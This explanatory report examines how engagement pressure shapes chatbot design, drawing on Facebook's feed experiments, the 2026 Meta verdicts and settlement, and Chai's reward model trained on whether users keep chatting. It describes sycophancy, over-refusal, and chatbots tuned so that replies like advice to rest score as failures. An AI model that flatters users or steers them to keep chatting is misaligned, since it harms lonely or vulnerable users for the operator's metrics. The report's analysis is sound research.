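# How commercial engagement pressure shapes chatbot refusals, tone and conversation endings

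## How usage numbers can influence what a chatbot says

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most run on a large language model, which learns patterns from huge amounts of text before its developer trains it further to be helpful and safe. Some companies sell chatbots as general assistants for work and study. Others run companion apps, which offer a friend, a partner or a fictional character to talk to. ChatGPT, the largest assistant, has more than 1 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

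Companies that run chatbots record how often people return and how long they stay. A company that wants to raise those numbers, or fears they will fall, may design its chatbot differently. Engagement pressure is the influence of that desire or fear on design decisions. It can affect which requests a chatbot declines, how warm its replies are and what happens when a user tries to leave. Outsiders have trouble observing it because companies often have other reasons for the same design choices.

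### What companies count

Engagement is how much people use a product, and companies measure it in messages, minutes, sessions or days of use. A student who sends a homework chatbot forty messages on a Sunday night is highly engaged that day. Retention is the share of users who come back after a given time. If 1,000 people try the homework chatbot on a Monday and 300 of them open it again the following Monday, its seven-day retention is 30%. Daily active users is the number of people who use a product on a given day, so the student counts once on Sunday whether she sends forty messages or one.

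These measures can change by different amounts. *Sports Agent* (2026), which describes a chatbot for sports data, compares usage in July 2026 with usage of a revised version in October. Seven-day retention rose to 2.39 times its earlier level, while the share of sessions with at least three questions rose to 1.5 times. It is uncertain how much of either rise came from the new version, since the sports calendar also changes between July and October.

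An A/B test deals with that problem by giving randomly chosen groups of users different versions of the product over the same days and comparing their behaviour. Half of the homework chatbot's users might get a version that ends each reply with a question, while the other half keep the old one. The company then counts how many in each half return the next day. Because users are assigned at random, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the closing questions. The count doesn't show why people came back or whether the extra visits did them any good.

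### Scores, flattery and refusals

Developers shape a model's replies partly through a reward signal, a score that training uses to make higher-scoring replies more likely. If each thumbs-up from a user adds to a reply's score, the model becomes more likely to produce the kinds of reply that people give a thumbs-up. Users rate only some replies, so developers often use those ratings to train a second model, called a reward model, which can predict scores for other replies, including ones no user has seen.

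Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests, as when a chatbot calls a student's weak essay brilliant. A refusal is a reply that declines all or part of a request, such as "I can't help with that" to someone who asks for a bomb recipe. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, as when a model refuses to tell a programmer how to kill a frozen process because of the word "kill". *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) defines the term slightly more narrowly, to cover only harmless requests that sound harmful.

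Refusals also vary in severity. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) includes a five-point scale for replies: 1 is a direct answer, 2 hedges or offers a safe alternative, 3 is a plain "can't" or "won't", 4 cites policy, and 5 scolds the user, blocks related safe requests or ends the conversation. A company can therefore change how its chatbot refuses without changing which requests are forbidden. Refusal styles have changed over time. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 72% of the 144 bare refusals from one older OpenAI model had identical wording, whereas newer models vary their phrasing and give reasons.

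### How chatbots earn money

MiniMax, a Chinese company whose products include chatbots, lists the usual sources of income in a draft prospectus. Subscribers pay in advance, and users can also buy credits to spend on virtual items in the apps. Advertisers pay mainly when someone views or clicks an ad, and business customers pay for the amount of text their software sends through MiniMax's models.

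Each source of revenue gives the company a different reason to care about usage. Subscriptions bring in more money when customers renew, so the company has a reason to protect retention. With in-app purchases, people who visit often have more occasions to spend. Advertising needs an audience, and most chatbot users do not subscribe. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) puts ChatGPT at over 50 million consumer subscribers and more than 900 million weekly users, or roughly one subscriber for every eighteen users.

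In January 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced a test of ads for users of the free version and the $8-a-month plan. By the end of August, OpenAI was earning from ads at a rate of $1 billion a year. Caixin's *ChatGPT广告业务上线不足200天 年化经常性收入达10亿美元* (2026) reported that advertisers pay for most of these ads by the click or by results. Under this pricing, an extra hour of chat earns nothing by itself, but more conversations give OpenAI more chances to show an ad that someone will click.

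Competitors disagree about whether advertising pushes a company towards longer conversations. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues that even ads kept apart from the replies would create an incentive to increase how long people spend and how often they visit, when the most useful conversation might be a short one. Anthropic has an interest in the argument, since it sells subscriptions and business contracts and keeps its own chatbot free of ads. OpenAI says that it does not optimise for time spent and that ads do not influence answers. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* raises a separate worry that users would have little reason to trust a model to put accuracy first if a company trained it to bring in advertising income.

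User growth can also help a company raise money from investors before its users bring in much revenue. MiniMax lost $465 million in 2024 on revenue of $30.5 million, yet retail investors oversubscribed its January 2026 share offering 1,848 times, according to Caixin Global's *MiniMax's Hong Kong IPO Oversubscribed 1,848 Times as AI Frenzy Builds* (2026). In its prospectus, MiniMax reported that average monthly users had risen from 3.1 million in 2023 to 27.6 million in the first nine months of 2025. OpenAI has filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* gives its valuation as $852 billion. Valuations like these depend on expectations about the future, so a stalled user count could lower them even in a quarter when revenue holds up.

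### Why a company may not want longer chats

Every reply uses computing power, which costs money and so weakens the incentive to increase usage. The computing that produces replies made up over 90% of MiniMax's cost of sales in each year its prospectus covers. In 2023, cost of sales was 124.7% of revenue, so the company lost money on its products even before research spending. The figure fell to 76.7% in the first nine months of 2025.

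If a subscriber pays a monthly fee *F*, sends *m* messages a month that each cost the company *c*, and stays for *n* months, the company's gross profit from that person is *n* × (*F* − *c* × *m*). This profit rises with each month the person stays but falls slightly with each message. For a free user who sees ads worth *a* per message, the profit is *n* × *m* × (*a* − *c*), so longer chats raise profit only if *a* is larger than *c*. These formulas leave out the possibility that people who chat more are also more likely to renew, in which case a higher *m* brings a higher *n*.

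The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that OpenAI's ChatGPT Plus plan loses money once usage passes 11.4% of the maximum, and its top plan once usage passes 5.7%, according to TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000* (2026). The break-even estimate for Anthropic's Pro plan is about 20%. The $14,000 in the headline is what outside developers would pay for the top plan's maximum usage, and 5.7% of that is about $800. If $800 of usage at list price uses up the $200 fee, the computing costs OpenAI around a quarter of the list price. Simon Willison, a heavy user, calculated in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that a month of his own coding work came to $2,180 at list prices, on two plans that together cost him $200.

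Both sets of figures come from coding and similar work, in which the software carries out many steps on its own. According to TechSpot, such tasks can use up to 1,000 times as much text as a standard prompt. Computing costs therefore give a company a strong reason to limit the programmers who use its software most, but a much weaker one to cut short a chat about someone's day.

Companies still ration use. OpenAI lets free users switch off ads if they accept fewer daily messages, which fits the algebra because a free message without an ad brings in nothing and still costs *c*. Paying customers face limits too, as TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* reported of the Plus plan. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) gives another reason to limit use, unrelated to computing costs. In its economic model, a single dominant company chooses the quality, advertising and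 price of each plan, and a larger usage allowance counts as higher quality. A better plan with ads earns more from advertisers, but it also tempts premium subscribers to switch down. The company may therefore limit the cheaper plan even where ads would pay for the extra use. This result is theoretical, not measured at any firm, and the model leaves out the rivals that real companies face.

### Four routes from a number to a reply

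Usage numbers can affect a chatbot's behaviour through the training signal, the choice of which version to launch, the written policy on refusals, or product features around the conversation.

Training is the most direct way for usage numbers to influence what a chatbot says. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes the method used on Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health support chatbot. At each turn, a language model writes several candidate replies, another model scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. The developers then train a model on the resulting preferences. To compare versions, they use a separate model that reads a finished conversation and estimates how likely the user is to return. Retention is part of a composite measure, and the paper states that it is not the objective.

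Training can also produce behaviour that nobody asked for. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations continued for more than twice as long after messages that expressed romantic interest as after messages that did not. This is a correlation, and people who were already absorbed in a conversation may have prompted the romance. But a developer that rewarded long conversations during training could end up with a more romantic chatbot.

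A company can use a usage number to choose which existing version of a chatbot to launch. *SAGE* (2026) describes how Slingshot AI revises Ash's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The company gives its best current prompt to real users, a program analyses their conversations and proposes alternatives, and an A/B test compares all the candidates at once. The main measure is the share of users who return the next day, while user ratings and the rate of problems in conversations are secondary. A company can also launch a cheaper or safer version only if retention does not drop.

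The influence of usage numbers on written policy is harder to trace, because any surviving evidence is in memos and drafts. Employees decide which requests the chatbot should decline and in what tone, and someone in a meeting may cite usage numbers showing that users leave after a refusal. Once a rule exists, developers can turn it into a score. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, the reward on harmless prompts is the average of two models' scores. One model rates how helpful the reply is, and the other follows written instructions to check whether it is a refusal. Rewording those instructions could change how often the trained model declines requests.

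A company can adjust product features such as reminders, notifications and follow-up messages without changing the model. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) reports logs from a companion chatbot that could speak first. The chatbot generated 57,038 candidate thoughts and voiced 441 of them unprompted, and users answered 92 of those within an hour. A rule against repeating a recent theme blocked most of the rest of the candidate thoughts. A company with such a system could loosen or tighten the rule based on how many users answered.

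These routes look alike to users. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a participant complained that "every chat ends with a series of questions" and compared the habit to social media. The questions might come from a reward signal, a line in the system prompt or a version that won an A/B test. They might also come from raters who found them helpful.

### Deciding whether engagement was the reason

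Attributing a design choice to engagement pressure requires asking what the company measured, who made the decision and what changed. It also requires checking whether concern for user welfare, complaints about over-refusal, competition or legal liability could explain the change equally well.

Suppose the homework chatbot used to lecture students who asked about drugs but now answers them factually, and next-day retention goes up. The company may have made the change to raise retention. Its staff may instead have thought that factual answers would keep students safer, grown tired of complaints about needless lectures, or noticed a rival answering the same questions. Its lawyers may have worried about the vague warnings in the old replies. Retention could well rise in each case, because people tend to return to a product that serves them better. Since the rise is about equally probable under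 each explanation, it shows that the change had an effect but gives little reason to prefer one explanation of why the company made it.

Other evidence distinguishes the explanations better. A memo from before the decision that gives retention as the reason would be strong evidence, as would a record showing that, because visits had fallen, the company rejected a change it believed was good for users. The memo's author also matters, since a growth team may want a change for one reason and the executive may approve it for another. The exact change matters too, because liability, for instance, might explain a new warning about medicines but would hardly explain a friendlier greeting.

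A company can have more than one reason for an openly stated retention target. *SAGE* defends next-day retention as a measure for Ash because the company can log it without surveys, heavier use correlates with improvement on a standard depression questionnaire, and too few people use the chatbot so far for longer-term clinical effects to show. These reasons concern welfare and practicality, but a business would want high retention anyway. The correlation is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who are getting better may be the ones who keep using the chatbot, while those it doesn't help stop. It would be more informative to know what the company does with a version that raises retention but worsens depression scores.

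Complaints about over-refusal are especially hard to separate from the pursuit of engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how developers openly optimised a chatbot model for engagement over 15 rounds of development in 15 months. They tracked false refusals and a preachy tone as faults to correct. An employee who only wanted the chatbot to stop turning away harmless requests would have made many of the same corrections. A company can have both motives at once, and the question then is whether it would have made the change if engagement had stayed flat.

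## Facebook's feed: safety changes judged by how often people came back

Facebook, whose parent company renamed itself Meta in 2021, ranked posts by predicted engagement years before most people had used a chatbot. Leaks, press reports and lawsuits have made an unusual amount of its internal research public. Some of it concerns safety changes that staff tested for their effect on sessions, the number of times people open Facebook.

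### How the feed scored posts

The News Feed is the list of posts that users see when they open Facebook. Facebook (2021) reported more than 1,000 candidate posts per user per day, so most people see only those near the top. Software predicts how likely a user is to like, share or comment on each post, and gives some of those actions more weight than others. Merrill and Oremus (2021) explained in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* that these weighted predictions add up to a single score for each post, and the feed sorts posts by that score.

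In January 2018, *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) announced that Facebook would favour posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people". Staff called the new measure meaningful social interactions, or MSI. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz) reported its weights for the first half of 2018. A like earned 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text earned 5, a reply to an event invitation earned 15, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. A comment of about five different words was long enough to count as significant. Facebook could then multiply the total by 0.5 if the people interacting were connected only through a group, or by 0.3 if they were strangers. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) gave the same weights for likes, reactions and significant comments, but listed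 5 points for a reply to an invitation and 30 for a significant RSVP.

Suppose one user posts a photo of a loaf of bread and another complains about a new parking rule. The table applies the weights to the interactions that the software predicts from each user's friends.

| Interaction | Points each | Bread photo | Parking complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 60 likes = 60 | 10 likes = 10 |
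| Reaction emojis | 5 | 4 emojis = 20 | 12 emojis = 60 |
| Significant comments | 30 | 2 comments = 60 | 9 comments = 270 |
| Total | | 140 | 340 |

The parking complaint easily outscores the bread post, despite having 31 interactions to its 66. It would still win if its interactions came from members of a shared group (170 points), but would lose if they came from strangers (102). The real feed used many more signals, but the example shows how a few long comments could outweigh dozens of likes. An insult earned as many points as congratulations of the same length.

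Facebook's staff had just over a month to choose the weights. According to Metz, they surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback felt meaningful. They also used experiments to estimate how many more posts people would write if they received extra likes or comments. The weights reflected both what people said they valued and what kept them posting.

### Why Facebook changed the formula

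Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as a sacrifice, predicting that people would spend less time on Facebook. He cited research that found passive viewing was worse for well-being than contact with other people. Hagey and Horwitz found another reason in internal memos. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. One employee gave both reasons in a training video, describing an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies and adding that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

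Tests in August 2018 showed that ranking the feed by "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) had slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. Hagey and Horwitz reported that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but according to a 2019 internal note cited by Metz, MSI increased the time people spent looking at the feed. The two accounts may use different measures. By early 2019, the ranking team had concluded that MSI was no longer an effective way to increase sessions.

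The new formula also gave publishers and political parties a reason to provoke arguments. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. The party had an interest in blaming Facebook, but a Facebook researcher who examined posts linking to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites found that posts with more negative comments got more clicks.

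### The "bad for the world" experiment

In November 2020, Facebook staff posted the results of a series of experiments called "P(Bad for the World)" on the company's internal network. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) reviewed the staff's summary and made the results public in a New York Times report, *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*.

A Facebook team asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to rate widely seen posts as bad. The team then trained a model to predict which posts users would rate as bad, and the feed moved those posts down. People saw less objectionable content, but they also opened Facebook less often. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," according to the summary, and the team tried a different approach. In a second experiment, the feed demoted a larger set of posts but moved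 each one down less. Facebook approved this weaker version, which left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce sessions or time spent.

The summary is strong evidence of engagement pressure because the people who ran the test gave the drop in sessions as their reason for weakening the change. It doesn't show that an executive rejected the stronger version. The team may have weakened it on its own because it knew that executives watched sessions closely. Roose and colleagues gave no figure for the drop, so it is unclear how much use Facebook protected by leaving more of these posts in view. The drop might also have been partly due to mistakes, if the model demoted posts that people wanted to see, but this is less likely because the team described the other results as good.

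A Facebook spokesman, Joe Osborne, replied that the company never made a feed change solely because of its effect on time spent. He added that the newspaper's sources had no authority over such decisions. His reply leaves open whether usage was one reason among several. It also refers to time spent, while the measure that fell in the first experiment was the number of sessions.

Zuckerberg had set a similar condition in April 2020. The feed boosted posts that people were likely to share or comment on further along a chain of reshares. Early tests had shown that reducing this boost for civic and health posts limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending it to other subjects. In a memo that Hagey and Horwitz reviewed, she reported that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but added,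 "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

Staff also included usage measures in the design of safety tests. An internal plan called *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* covered three ways to slow harmful viral posts in countries at risk of violence, one of which was to remove this same boost for all posts. The team planned to measure inflammatory content and misinformation alongside "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions". A company could reasonably want to know how much a change would reduce usage before deciding on it, but Stepanov's memo shows that at Facebook such a reduction could decide whether the change was made.

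### Proposals that staff called "antigrowth"

Facebook had considered broader changes in 2017 and 2018, when a task force called Common Ground looked for ways to make the site less divisive. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) describes several of its ideas. If two members of a parenting group fought about vaccines, moderators could move the argument to a temporary subgroup. Facebook could also recommend a wider range of groups than people would normally come across. The task force warned that such features might lower engagement and called some of them "antigrowth". Executives largely shelved the work, and the task force disbanded.

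But much of the recorded opposition concerned politics and fairness. Joel Kaplan, the policy chief, called efforts to make conversations more civil "paternalistic", according to people familiar with his comments. Staff had found more far-right than far-left publishers and accounts in the United States, so even a rule against clickbait affected conservatives more, and Facebook was already facing accusations of bias against them. Lindsey Shepard, a former marketing director who helped set up the review process, said the process addressed a reasonable concern that engineers might let their own politics influence the site.

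One proposal, Sparing Sharing, would have reduced the influence of extremely active users. Someone who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 items had more influence on the ranking than someone who interacted with 15, and the most active accounts were far more partisan than average. Kaplan worried about the proposal's effect on publishers who simply had enthusiastic followers. After hearing both sides, Zuckerberg told the team to go ahead but to cut the weighting by 80%. A wish to be fair to keen users could explain this decision just as well as a wish to protect engagement. Kaplan later told Horwitz and Seetharaman that he had been trying to bring "discipline, rigor and responsibility" to the process, and that executives had approved other changes to improve civic discussion.

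A similar dispute arose over a tool to demote "hate bait", posts that break no rule but attract many hateful comments. Roose and colleagues reported that Facebook limited the tool to groups after its policy staff found that wider use would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of this work, disputed that account and denied that politics or lost usage had stopped the project. He argued that wider use could punish publishers for their followers' comments and let hostile users get a page demoted by posting abuse on it.

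### Project Daisy: hiding the like count

Documents that former Facebook employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 include test results for Project Daisy, which hid the like counts on other people's posts but let users see their own. Facebook and its sister app Instagram hoped to make teenagers less anxious about how many likes they received. From the start, staff also wanted the project to show that the company "cares about wellbeing".

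On Instagram, revenue fell by 1.0%, give or take 0.9 percentage points, and clicks on ads fell by about 0.9%. Engagement declined among teenagers and among users overall. People cared less about likes, and those who tried the feature said it had good effects on them and on others. They also found it harder to tell which posts were popular, and some missed using popularity to judge what was worth reading.

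The Facebook test took place only in Australia. Teenagers worried less about being judged, but older users had already worried little about likes. Sessions and posting fell. The estimated revenue loss was 0.23%, give or take 2.29 percentage points, so the test couldn't distinguish a small loss from none.

Researchers tentatively recommended launching the feature on Instagram, calling it "a judgment call", but advised against launching it on Facebook because likes were not a major concern for most people there. Teenagers made up only around 5% of Facebook's users. Instagram did not launch it in March 2020 as planned. A later internal document gave the options of launching it with adjustments or blocking the launch because the feature had missed commercial targets, including revenue. Instagram released it in May 2021 as a setting that users had to switch on.

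Revenue was clearly part of the discussion. Instagram said publicly that some people benefited from hidden like counts while others found them annoying, and the tests also support that explanation. Making the feature optional respected both groups, but an optional setting also reaches fewer people and so costs less revenue. The company could have offered the same choice with like counts hidden by default.

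### Losses that Facebook accepted

Facebook sometimes knowingly accepted lower usage. Facebook (2018) reported that changes in late 2017, including showing fewer viral videos, had reduced time on the site by roughly 50 million hours a day. That was about 5% of the total, according to WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time on Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018), while daily users rose slightly to 1.4 billion. The loss works out at about two minutes a day per daily user. It shows that executives would accept shorter visits, at least while the number of visitors kept rising, but it is little evidence of whether they would accept fewer visits.

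Some safety changes did not measurably reduce how much people used Facebook. Facebook originally gave the angry emoji the same weight as other reactions, five times that of a like. Reason (2021) pointed out that the love emoji got the same boost and that people clicked it about 25 times as often as the angry one, so the formula promoted affection much more often than anger. But Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Staff proposed lower weights that year, but the company did not cut the angry emoji's weight to zero until September 2020. Merrill and Oremus reported that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, while their activity stayed the same. Fear of lost engagement may have contributed to the delay, but one employee attributed an earlier rejection to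 caution about treating emotions differently.

In August 2021, Facebook announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, an engineering vice president, told Hagey and Horwitz that the downsides of engagement-based measures outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects like politics. Zuckerberg had declined to adopt a similar change broadly the year before.

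It is also uncertain how much a feed changes people's opinions. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization* describes experiments around the 2020 US election that altered what people saw. Showing posts in chronological order made users less likely to engage with political content but did not affect their political knowledge or activities such as signing petitions. None of the changes substantively affected polarisation. These results don't rule out the effect the Polish party described, because parties have the same reasons to write angry posts when only some users' feeds change.

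The company has long argued that safety and profit go together. In 2021, it responded to the leaks by saying that the accusation of putting profit before safety "misunderstands where our own commercial interests lie", as quoted in The Daily Beast's *These Are the Most Damning Bits From ‘The Facebook Papers’*. Zuckerberg made a similar point in court in 2026, asking why people would keep using a product that gave them a bad experience. This is plausible over several years, since people may eventually leave a site that makes them unhappy. But in an experiment lasting a few weeks, lost visits will show up long before any loyalty that a healthier feed might earn.

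### The 2026 verdicts and settlement

Two juries ruled against Meta within a day of each other in March 2026. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman identified as Kaley, who had used YouTube from the age of 6 and Instagram from 11, said the apps had worsened her depression and body-image problems. A US legal provision called Section 230 generally protects websites from liability for what users post, so her lawyers focused on design features such as endless scrolling, constant notifications, autoplay and beauty filters. The jury awarded her $6 million, with Meta responsible for 70% (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). Meta and Google argued that her difficulties had other causes, including abuse at home.

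The jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. The verdict shows that a jury can hold a company liable for its product's design, but it concerns one person's history, not young users in general. The trial judge refused a new trial in June. Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), and they had questioned throughout the trial whether the case intruded on Section 230.

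A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million under the state's consumer protection law for misleading people about the safety of Instagram and Facebook. The verdict concerned Meta's claims and its failure to protect children from predators, so it established less about engagement features. In August, a judge in the same case added $567 million for treatment and prevention programmes. Moon (2026), in *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico*, reported that the judge also found Meta to be a public nuisance. KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico* adds that the order required changes to how Meta's services work. A $25 billion order against Meta in October came from a separate New Mexico case about privacy and content moderation.

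On August 26, eight days into a federal trial, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. It will pay between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026). Instagram and Facebook will limit users under 18 to a combined two hours a day, with pauses after 15, 60 and 90 minutes, and block them from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift the daily limit and the night block, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Meta must also offer under-18s a feed without personalised ranking and hide like counts from them, which goes further than the optional setting for like counts that came out of Project Daisy. An independent auditor will monitor compliance.

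If TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube accept comparable terms, the daily limit will fall to one hour and the night block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta (2026) called on TikTok and YouTube to join, arguing that teenagers move between dozens of apps a day. This is a reasonable welfare argument, because a limit on one app may send teenagers to another, but shared limits would also protect Meta from losing those hours to competitors.

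The settlement changes the design of Meta's products without establishing that the old design was unlawful. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Some observers doubted that courts would have upheld the same restrictions if a law had imposed them. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge has approved the deal. Thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue.

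### What carries over to chatbots

A chatbot company could repeat almost every step of the "bad for the world" experiment. Suppose the homework chatbot starts telling students to go to bed when they write after midnight. In an A/B test, they sleep more but return less often, so the team makes the reminder gentler until visits recover. Meta, which now runs companion chatbots as well as feeds, later faced complaints that safety rules made the chatbots boring.

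Facebook's MSI formula treated long comments as a sign of meaningful contact, and chatbot developers can make the same mistake with thumbs-up ratings. A thumbs-up is only a rough sign that a reply helped, since users may also give one to a reply that flatters them.

The comparison with chatbots is weaker when it comes to who produces the words. A feed selects from posts that other people wrote, but a chatbot writes the reply itself and can produce flattery for one person that no friend would have posted. A chatbot's developer also has more control over the result. Facebook could change its formula but still had to wait for publishers and political parties to change what they wrote, whereas the developer can retrain the model or rewrite its instructions.

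Users will probably never know about a post that their feed demotes, but they see a chatbot's refusal immediately and may complain or try a rival. Chatbot companies therefore have a stronger reason to reduce refusals, even if they ignore sessions. Longer use is also less reliably profitable for a chatbot than for a feed, because each reply costs money to compute.

Section 230 protects companies from liability for other people's content, so Kaley's lawyers had to separate the design of the apps from the posts on them. That defence may be harder to apply to a chatbot, because its replies come from the company's own model.

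## Chai: a chatbot trained to keep conversations going

Chai Research, which runs the companion app Chai, applied a score much like Facebook's to replies from its own language model. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, March 2023) describes the company's method from the training data to the test results. The paper came out less than four months after ChatGPT's release.

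The paper describes engagement and entertainment as the critical properties to optimise in a social chatbot, and Chai Research's blog calls retention on day 30 the company's "north star metric". This is an ordinary goal for an entertainment app, since people who enjoy a story usually want more of it. But people can also keep writing because they are lonely or upset, and the method could not distinguish those reasons from enjoyment.

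### How the system chose a reply

Chai's staff thought paying people to rank replies for a reward model was slow and expensive. They also argued that an outsider can judge whether a reply is accurate more easily than whether it is engaging. They used the behaviour of Chai's own users instead of paid rankings.

They began with GPT-J 6B, a freely available language model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They then fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on novels and other literature because ordinary conversation data had produced bland replies.

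The next step was to label old replies as engaging or not. The company had 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a chatbot reply, with a record of how many messages the user sent afterwards. A reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least *K* more messages. In a conversation of *T* turns, where a turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply to it, the label *y* of reply number *i* is:

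*yᵢ* = 1 if *i* ≤ *T* − *K*, and *yᵢ* = 0 otherwise.

The paper's formula puts the reply at the boundary in both classes, but the explanation in words is clear. With *K* = 1, a reply counts as engaging if the user answers it.

The team then trained a reward model on these labels, using versions of GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model. Given the recent conversation and a possible next reply *r*, the reward model produces a score *R*(*r*) between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the reply is engaging.

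When a user sends a message, the fine-tuned chatbot drafts *N* different replies. The reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the winner:

reply sent = argmax *R*(*rⱼ*), for *j* = 1, 2, …, *N*.

"Argmax" means the draft with the highest score. If four drafts score 0.91, 0.84, 0.88 and 0.62, the app sends the one with 0.91. This is called best-of-*N* selection, and Slingshot AI later used the same basic idea to generate training data for Ash. Selecting replies this way doesn't change the chatbot itself, but Irvine and colleagues saw it as a first step towards reinforcement learning, which would build the preference for high-scoring replies into the chatbot.

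### Labelling a conversation by hand

Suppose a user talks to a retired sea captain for six turns and then closes the app.

| Turn | What the captain's reply does | User messages still to come | Label if *K* = 1 | Label if *K* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Welcomes the user aboard | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Starts a story about a storm | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Breaks off as the mast cracks | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Jokes about the user's three nights without sleep | 2 | 1 | 1 |
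| 5 | Picks up the story again | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | Tells the user to put the phone down and rest | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The joke about sleeplessness counts as a success because the user kept talking. The advice to rest counts as a failure because the user stopped replying, whether they went to bed, lost their connection or took offence. With *K* = 2, the fifth reply also counts as a failure, on the theory that a conversation may start to get dull before the user leaves.

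One label like this means little, since every conversation ends somewhere. But over millions of conversations, chance endings tend to average out, and the reward model learns which kinds of reply come last unusually often, presumably including advice to stop chatting.

Chai users could also press a button to regenerate a reply they disliked, which was a more direct sign of dissatisfaction. The team therefore tried a label that was 1 if the user kept the reply and 0 if they asked for another. A combined label was 1 only if the user kept the reply and the conversation continued.

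### What the tests measured

The quick measure of success was mean conversation length, the average number of messages that users sent per conversation. For *M* conversations of *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₘ turns, it is:

*MCL* = (*T*₁ + *T*₂ + … + *T*ₘ) / *M*.

Conversations on Chai varied widely in length. Of the 531,044 conversations on 25 October 2022, half had ten messages or fewer, while 1.2%, or about 6,400, had more than 500. Since a few very long conversations could skew the average length, the team counted only conversations with at most 100 messages. A change that stretched a conversation from 90 messages to 150 would therefore have removed it from the average. The cap makes statistical sense, but it excluded the conversations in which unhealthy dependence would be easiest to see.

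Each A/B test compared the chatbot with and without a reward model. The team tracked conversation length for twelve hours, or longer if a group had fewer than 20,000 sessions by then. If a version beat the previous best, they ran a longer test on new users, with at least 10,000 in each group, and recorded who returned over the next thirty days. *CharacterFlywheel* describes seven-day tests for the same purpose at Meta.

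### Longer conversations and returning users

The Chai paper's abstract reports a gain of up to 70% in mean conversation length, but the highest figure in the text and tables of the results is about 54%, from a test that also switched to a differently fine-tuned chatbot. Parts of the paper are a rough draft, with "X%" as a placeholder for a missing number, so the 70% is somewhat uncertain. A large effect is still well supported. Conversations were 50.9% longer (±1.7 percentage points) with a reward model trained on 12 million labelled replies to predict whether the conversation would continue.

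The thirty-day test compared three versions of the label, all with the smallest reward model. The figures are changes relative to a chatbot with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Rate of regenerated replies | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user keeps the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
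| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

If 100 of 1,000 new users would have come back on day 30 anyway, a 30.3% improvement means about 130 came back. The margins of error on retention are around 4.5 percentage points, so the gap between +24.7% and +30.3% could be partly chance.

The gap between +12.1% and +24.7% is harder to dismiss. Training the reward model to predict whether users would continue produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Training it to predict which replies users would keep barely lengthened conversations but brought many more people back a month later. This fits the idea that people return to a chatbot whose replies they like. Chai Research chose the combined label, giving up some conversation length for better retention, which suggests the company wanted more than longer chats.

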